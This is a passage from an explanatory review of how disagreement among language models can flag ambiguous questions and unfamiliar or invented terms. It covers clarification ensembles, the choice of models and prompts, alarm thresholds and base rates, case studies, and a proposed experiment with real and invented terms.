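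Clearer instructions improved agreement. In one task, coders judged whether texts about international crises had political rather than military content. After the researchers rewrote the instructions with sharper definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The coders had written the new rules and were labelling the same texts again, which may have inflated their improvement. But most of the recent models, which had only the rewritten instructions to guide them, also agreed more with the coders.

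Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions. The researchers advise excluding models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other, because those models' disagreement may reflect weakness rather than ambiguity.

Disagreement may therefore come from a property of the text that more knowledge would not remove. A model could have all the facts about a crisis and still lack a researcher's rule for separating political from military content. In the same study, texts with rarer words did not produce significantly more disagreement among models. This is only weak evidence about unfamiliar concepts, since the texts weren't chosen to contain any.

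### When ambiguity looks like ignorance

Ambiguity is usually classed as aleatoric uncertainty, which Hamidieh and colleagues estimate from within-model variation. This captures ambiguity only if a model interprets the question differently from one answer to the next. Suppose one model always names the actor from the 1967 film and another always names the one from 2016. Within-model variation is then zero, so all of the ambiguity is counted in the epistemic score, as uncertainty about which model to trust.

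Models seem to commit to one reading of a text fairly often. Nakamura and colleagues had seven open models label each text ten times at temperature 1. Three of them changed their labels significantly more often on texts that the human coders had disagreed about, but the other four did not. Gemma 3 12B, for example, changed its label on 3.3% of those texts and 2.1% of the others.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested how different sources of uncertainty affect methods that estimate uncertainty from a single model. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single answer, one had several valid answers (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacked the details needed to answer it. They scored 16 methods by how well discarding the most uncertain answers improved the quality of the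 remaining set, with 0 for random discarding and 1 for perfect discarding.

All 16 methods did worse when the test added other kinds of question to the single-answer ones. Semantic entropy's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when all three kinds were included. Asking a model to state its confidence scored 0.61 on single-answer questions but 0.26 on those with several valid answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that uncertainty measures performed close to chance on ambiguous questions.

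*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that uncertainty scores predict errors better when combined with a signal of ambiguity. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification by default. A system therefore usually has to ask the model whether a question is ambiguous.

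### Clarifying the input and asking again

If a question is ambiguous, specifying the intended reading should make the answers agree. If the model lacks knowledge, its answers should continue to vary. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. One model writes several clarified versions of a question, and a model answers each version repeatedly. Then

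entropy of the averaged answers = disagreement between clarifications + average entropy after clarification

This is the ensemble decomposition with clarifications in place of models, but its two terms have swapped meanings. The disagreement term estimates ambiguity, and the average entropy estimates lack of knowledge.

The question "What is a mole?" can be given two equally weighted clarifications, "in zoology" and "in chemistry". The word has an established meaning in each field, a burrowing animal in zoology and a unit for the amount of a substance in chemistry.

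| What the model does | Total | Ambiguity | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both senses | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Knows the animal, and guesses evenly between two meanings in chemistry | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Knows the animal, and describes it both times | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The method works in the first two rows, but in the third, the model's ignorance of the chemical sense hides the ambiguity. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) call this suppression in *From Answers to Interpretations*. They also describe the opposite error, inflation, in which a model answers two equivalent clarifications differently and so makes a clear question look ambiguous.

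A user could run the same check on several models. If three of five models describe the animal and two describe the unit, 60% of the pairs disagree. The user could then ask all five about moles in chemistry. If they now agree, the first disagreement was probably about which sense the user meant. If they still disagree, the two senses can't be the whole explanation.

#### How well the separation works

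Hou and colleagues detected ambiguous questions in a set of 200 from AmbigQA with an AUROC of 0.72 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. The AUROC rose to 0.90 with the dataset's own clarifications, which means that much of the difficulty is in finding the right interpretations.

Nahum and colleagues propose counting the distinct readings without generating answers, so that gaps in the answering model's knowledge can't affect the result. Across three datasets and newer models, this raised the average AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.63, though it needed far less generated text. A user should expect many mistakes at either level.

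Clarification also reduces uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) had a second model read ten varied answers to each question and decide why they differed. One question was who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Arthur Meighen replaced Robert Borden in July of that year. Some answers named Meighen and others Borden, with the dates of the handover, which suggested that they differed because the question was ambiguous.

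The researchers then clarified the AmbigQA questions and asked again. For questions attributed to ambiguity, entropy fell by 37% with Llama 3 8B and 42% with GPT-3.5. For questions attributed to missing knowledge, it fell by 24% and 30%, respectively. The larger fall for ambiguous questions is expected, but a fall in disagreement does not by itself show that a question was ambiguous. Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, because they had selected questions with unusually varied answers.

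Clarifying a question does little to reduce disagreement when the question has many valid answers. "Name an animal that lives in the desert" is clear, but one model may answer "camel" and another "scorpion". Hou and colleagues treat the entropy that remains after clarification as lack of knowledge, which assumes that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. Their method would therefore count this variety as ignorance.

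### Why this fails for an invented word

An invented word has no established senses, but a model can still write clarifications for it. Suppose three models describe "entermolecule chemistry" as the chemistry of the gut and two as the study of forces between molecules. A clarifying model could treat these as two senses. If the user then asks about "entermolecule chemistry, in the sense of gut chemistry", all five models will probably agree, because the question now contains the answer. The disagreement disappears as it did for "mole", so the invented word looks like an ambiguous real one.

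A stricter test by Tang and colleagues has the same weakness. It has four steps:

1. The model lists all the plausible answers to a question.
2. It writes a clarified question for each answer.
3. It answers each clarified question several times.
4. The test keeps an answer only if the model reliably returns to it.

The system should decline to answer if no answers survive, give the answer if one survives, and ask the user what they meant if several do. For the *Jungle Book* question, a model that knows both films should keep both actors. But a model that invents two meanings for "entermolecule chemistry" could return to each just as reliably, and the system would ask the user which they meant. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the test by consistently repeating a factual error.

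A clarification that names only the field reveals less about the term's meaning. If a user asked about "entermolecule chemistry, as used in chemistry", the models would still have to invent a meaning, and they would still disagree if they invented different ones. If they agree, the user still needs outside evidence, such as a dictionary or a published use of the term, to know whether the term really has that meaning.

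## How should a disagreement signal be set up and tested?

Disagreement among models is most useful for deciding which concepts someone should check. How well it works depends on the choice of models, prompts and scoring rules, and a user can test most of these choices in advance on familiar concepts.

### Choosing the models

Giving one model several personas is cheaper than using several models, but it produces much less variety. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a project that labels what maths tutors do in online lessons. Two experts had labelled each of 825 tutor statements with one of 29 teaching moves, such as giving a hint, or with none. GPT-4o then imitated each expert, using personas drawn from the experts' doctoral theses. The two personas disagreed on 110 statements, while the real experts had initially disagreed on 336.

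They also gave the same personas to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Labels from one model under different personas had a kappa of 0.68 to 0.90, while labels from different models under the same persona had a kappa of 0.48 to 0.64. Models from different providers disagreed more than models from the same provider, although this test included only one same-provider pair.

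Each added model helps less when the models' errors are correlated. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), seven models had an average error correlation of 0.285, which makes them equivalent to 2.58 independent models by the formula for effective number. Three locally run models had a correlation of 0.34 and were equivalent to 1.79. At a correlation of 0.285, going from five models to ten raises the effective number only from 2.3 to 2.8, and adding more can't raise it above 3.5.

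Even one extra model can be useful. Hamidieh and colleagues paired Mistral 7B with a single partner and varied the partner's size. The total score detected errors better than Mistral's own variation did, even when the partner was less than half Mistral's size. Larger partners helped more on trivia questions, but they need more computation. Xue and colleagues point out that checking a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one adds ten times the original computation.

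To detect unfamiliar concepts, a user should also turn off web search and find out when each model's training data ends, since older and newer models can disagree about a recent word.

### Samples and prompts

Xue and colleagues drew ten answers from each model, but they cite earlier work that found little improvement beyond three to five answers. Two answers from each of five models is a reasonable starting point. This gives 40 pairs of answers from different models and five pairs within a model, one for each model. Five pairs are too few to measure within-model variation reliably for one concept, but enough to estimate its average over many concepts.

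It makes sense to ask separately whether a concept exists and what it means, since the models in Jung and Gonen's tests went along with nonexistent concepts about half as often when asked the first question. The questions should go in separate conversations, because a model that has just accepted a term may be more willing to define it. Suitable prompts might be:

- Is "entermolecule chemistry" an established term in chemistry? Answer yes, no or not sure.
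- In chemistry, what does "entermolecule chemistry" mean? Answer in one sentence of at most 25 words, or reply "unknown".

The word limit reduces differences in detail, which can look like disagreement. Naming the field removes some ambiguity without giving away the meaning.

### Scoring refusals

A program that compares text will score five replies of "unknown" as perfect agreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* describes a similar mistake in testing a system that translates database code from Oracle's format to PostgreSQL's. One measure of success was how closely the translated code's output matched the original's. Two empty outputs have a similarity of 1, and Oracle printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 pieces of code, so an empty translation outscored the real system. The developers now try each measure on a system that does nothing before they trust it. The equivalent test here is to give the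 scoring program five sets of answers that all read "unknown". If it rates the concepts as familiar, the program needs fixing.

It is safer to keep two scores:

refusal rate = share of answers that decline to define the concept

disagreement = share of pairs of definitions from different models that differ in meaning

The system can then flag a concept if either score exceeds its threshold. If fewer than two models give a definition, there is nothing to compare, so the program should record disagreement as missing rather than zero. It should also record technical failures separately from refusals. In the database project, a single network outage showed up as 109 failed translations.

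### Setting the threshold

The similarity floor and the ordinary rate of disagreement both vary, so a user can set the alarm threshold by running the whole procedure on familiar concepts of the same type, such as 100 established chemistry terms, and choosing the score that only 10% of them exceed. About 10% of other familiar chemistry terms should then trigger false alarms. If either of two scores can trigger an alarm, allowing a 5% false alarm rate for each keeps the total at or below roughly 10%.

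The actual false-alarm rate will typically differ from the target by about 3 percentage points with 100 terms and 1.5 points with 400. Xue and colleagues chose their thresholds on 400 questions and found that they worked almost as well on other questions from the same dataset. A threshold may not work for another field, prompt or set of models.

Noise in the scoring can also change which concepts the system flags. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a judge model changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0. Scoring the same concepts twice shows how many flags depend on this noise.

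Testing on familiar concepts shows only the false-alarm rate. To measure how many unfamiliar concepts the system catches, a user also needs concepts that the models can't know, such as the invented terms in *PhantomBench*.

### How often a flag is right

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common unfamiliar concepts are. Suppose a detector flags 60% of unfamiliar concepts and 10% of familiar ones. These percentages and the numbers of concepts in the table are invented.

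| Among 1,000 concepts | 100 are unfamiliar | 10 are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar concepts flagged | 60 | 6 |
| Familiar concepts flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Flags that are right | 60 of 150 (40%) | 6 of 105 (6%) |
| Unfamiliar concepts among those not flagged | 40 of 850 (4.7%) | 4 of 895 (0.4%) |

The detector is the same in both columns, with an AUROC of 0.75. In general, if a share b of all concepts is unfamiliar, and the detector flags a share u of those and a share f of familiar ones, then

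share of flags that are right = b × u / (b × u + (1 − b) × f)

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.6% for half the flags to be right when only 1% of concepts are unfamiliar. A user could instead apply a second test to the flagged concepts. If this test had the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first, and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, an average of 3.6 unfamiliar concepts and 9.9 familiar ones would stay flagged. About 27% of the remaining flags would be right, but the system would miss more than six of the ten unfamiliar concepts. Two real tests would probably share some errors, so the improvement would be smaller.

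An experiment with equal numbers of real and invented terms makes any detector look better than it will be in use. With the same rates, 86% of the detector's flags in such an experiment would be right. Before relying on a detector, a user should check a random sample of real prompts by hand to estimate how many contain unfamiliar concepts.

### Checking what the signal flags

A detector with many false alarms can still be worthwhile if missing an unfamiliar concept is much worse than having to check a flag. Two projects from autumn 2026 used disagreement this way to direct people's attention.

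In the tutoring project, He and colleagues wanted to improve the codebook, the written instructions that define each label. They had six models from six providers label 6,595 statements using an early version. They measured disagreement about each statement as the entropy of the models' votes divided by log₂ of the number of models. This value is 0 if all six models choose the same label, 0.56 if they split three, two and one, and 1 if they choose six different labels.

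The two experts then gave feedback on disputed cases in three ways, and GPT-5.6 Sol revised the codebook. To compare the versions, the researchers had the six models apply each one to 4,032 other statements and combined the models' votes.

| Codebook | Time per expert on this feedback | Agreement with expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | none | 53.4% |
| Revised by GPT-5.6 Sol alone | none | 53.1% |
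| Experts edited the model's proposed revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions about the disagreements | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed statements and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months of work | not comparable | 57.8% |

In the most successful method, each expert labelled 60 disputed statements without seeing the models' votes. Most of the improvement was in the labels that the models had disagreed about most. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken labels and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.295 to 0.568 for those labels and from 0.660 to 0.727 for the labels with the least disagreement.

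A few hours of feedback therefore produced a better codebook for these models than six months of ordinary revision. But the experts gave this feedback after finishing the six months of work, so they already knew the difficult cases. The study also covered only one project with two experts. It had no comparison group in which experts labelled randomly chosen statements, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing disputed ones.

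The models disagreed about where one label ended and another began, not about unfamiliar concepts. Most of these disagreements would be false alarms for a novelty detector, but the experts still learned from them where the instructions needed work.

#### A silent error in translated code

The other case is the database project in *Beyond Leaderboards* (October 2026). The system had accepted a code translation that ran without an error message but behaved differently from the original. The developers noticed only because they had tried another model to save money, and it translated the same code differently. When they read both versions, they found that the first model's was wrong.

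The system needed this kind of warning because its own checks were weak. PostgreSQL accepts a function without checking that everything the function refers to exists, so about 78% of the "ok" verdicts in one test were uninformative. In a later run, the system accepted 114 of 216 pieces of code, and 25 of the 114 were wrong or impossible to verify.

*Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026), an earlier study by the same group, supports the developers' view that agreement is only weak evidence. Three implementers translated database code from the same written specification. They agreed about 83% of the time, with or without the specification, but only 19 of 42 test results matched those of a real Oracle database. Their disagreements exposed 12 gaps in the specification, including three that led to code PostgreSQL rejected. Comparison could reveal those three errors because only one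 implementer made each of them.

The developers settle disagreements by running the code on a real Oracle database. Someone checking a flagged concept likewise needs evidence from outside the models, because asking another model only adds another vote.

### Small draft models in place of an ensemble

Running several large models is expensive, so Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, approximated an ensemble with small ones. Some systems already use a small draft model to speed up a large target model. The draft suggests the next few tokens, and the target checks them all at once. Park and colleagues train several drafts to imitate the target, each on a different part of a set of answers that the target wrote. Then, for each token,

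estimated epistemic uncertainty = disagreement among the drafts + distance from the drafts' average to the target's average

The first term is the disagreement term of the ensemble decomposition. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which corrects for drafts that agree with one another but not with the target. The target's average is taken over many slightly altered copies of the target. Since running all the copies would defeat the purpose, Park and colleagues train another model to predict their average.

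Park and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K school mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the target and six 3-billion-parameter drafts. Compared with untrained drafts, the method reduced the typical error in the uncertainty estimate by 38%, from 0.327 to 0.204. Drafts trained on the same data from different starting weights did much worse, with an error of 0.317. They report that such drafts become too similar, much as in Young's theorem.

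Training the drafts brought the scores closer in size to the reference values but didn't improve the detection of wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.784 with trained drafts, 0.785 with untrained drafts and 0.782 with TokUR, an existing method that runs several altered copies of the target. Training hardly changed which answers scored highest.

The reference values are also questionable. Park and colleagues defined the true uncertainty as disagreement among three copies of the target with random noise added to their weights. Such copies tend to repeat the target's mistakes, so the drafts were learning to reproduce a measure that often misses those mistakes.

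Whether the method saves computation depends on the size of the draft models. Using six 1-billion-parameter drafts and one pass through the large model took 42% less computation than TokUR, with an AUROC of 0.778. With 3-billion-parameter drafts, the method took 8% more computation than TokUR. Park and colleagues call the added computation negligible because the drafts are already running, but this is true only for a system that already runs all six.

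Nobody seems to have tried the method on unfamiliar concepts, where it could go wrong in two ways. Drafts that imitate the target may learn to make up the same things. They are also smaller, so they may not know rare concepts that the target knows, and would then raise false alarms. The method also requires access to the target's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

### A proposed experiment

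Existing studies don't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of shared bias, which can arise when a name suggests the same meaning to every model. An experiment could vary the two factors independently.

| | Name suggests a meaning | Name suggests little |
|---|---|---|
| Real term | ring-opening reaction | Grignard reaction |
| Invented term | ring-halving reaction | Tarvell reaction |

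Each real term should have an invented partner from the same field, with the same grammatical form and a similar length. To classify the names, researchers could ask people who don't know the terms to guess their meanings. If most people guess the same thing, the name is suggestive. Researchers should also search for each invented term to make sure that nobody uses it.

Several models would then define every term in a sentence. People would judge whether pairs of definitions match, without knowing which group a term belongs to. Judge models could handle the remaining pairs if they agreed well with people on a sample. The possible explanations predict different rates of disagreement:

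| Term | Only familiarity matters | Only the name matters | Either one is enough for agreement | Models share a default answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, suggestive | low | low | low | low |
| Real, not suggestive | low | high | low | low |
| Invented, suggestive | high | low | low | low |
| Invented, not suggestive | high | high | high | low |

Two comparisons matter most. Comparing invented terms that have suggestive names with invented terms that don't shows how the name affects disagreement when no model can know the meaning. Comparing real terms with invented ones, all without suggestive names, shows how familiarity affects disagreement when the name gives little help. The third explanation seems most likely, given the evidence on invented package names and one-word answers. If it is right, disagreement will flag "Tarvell reaction" as unfamiliar but not "ring-halving reaction".

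If each term is scored as either agreed or disputed, and about half are disputed, a comparison with 100 terms per group can reliably detect only differences larger than about 14 percentage points. With 400 terms per group, the limit falls to 7 points.

#### Models from before and after a word appeared

Real and invented terms may still differ after matching. Recent words avoid this problem because the same word is unfamiliar to models whose training data end before it appeared and may be familiar to later ones. Researchers could compare a group of older models with a group of newer ones from the same companies, using words whose first appearance can be dated, such as the Korean neologisms that Kim, Jeon and Lee collected. They would leave out words from around the models' cutoff dates.

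Newer models may agree more about all words, so the experiment also needs long-established words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older models disagree about 70% of the recent words and 30% of the established ones, while the newer models disagree about 35% and 25%. The gap between older and newer models is 35 points for recent words and 5 points for established ones, so the estimated effect of unfamiliarity would be 30 points. If shared bias dominates, this effect should be small, especially for words whose form suggests a meaning.

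Recent words, unlike invented ones, also have real meanings, so when the older models agree about a recent word, researchers can check whether they worked out the right meaning. The signal has failed only if the models agree on a wrong one.

#### Cheaper rivals

Comparing definitions from several models is worthwhile only if it detects unfamiliar concepts better than cheaper methods do, or adds something to them. The experiment should include at least these three:

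- **Asking whether the concept exists.** This takes one short answer from one model.
- **Corpus frequency.** Counting how often a term appears in a large text collection requires no model at all. But the collection may differ from the model's training data, and it will lack words that arose later.
- **Repeated sampling of one model.** To keep the comparison fair, the single model should give as many answers as the whole ensemble.

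Researchers should report the AUROC of each method alone and of all of them combined. They should not use the same corpus counts both to select the unfamiliar terms and to detect them, because corpus frequency would then automatically score best.

Simple methods can do about as well as language models. *Beyond Leaderboards* describes an earlier study in which three language models judged whether software specifications were faulty. Their balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to faulty and sound specifications, were 0.81, 0.87 and 0.89. A rule that used only the length of the specification scored 0.88.

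Disagreement between models is most likely to add information when each model keeps repeating its own invented answer, because repeatedly sampling one model would not reveal the invention. When an invented term has a suggestive name, asking models whether the term exists will probably work better. Five models could all define a "ring-halving reaction" in the same way and still reply, when asked, that it is not an established term.
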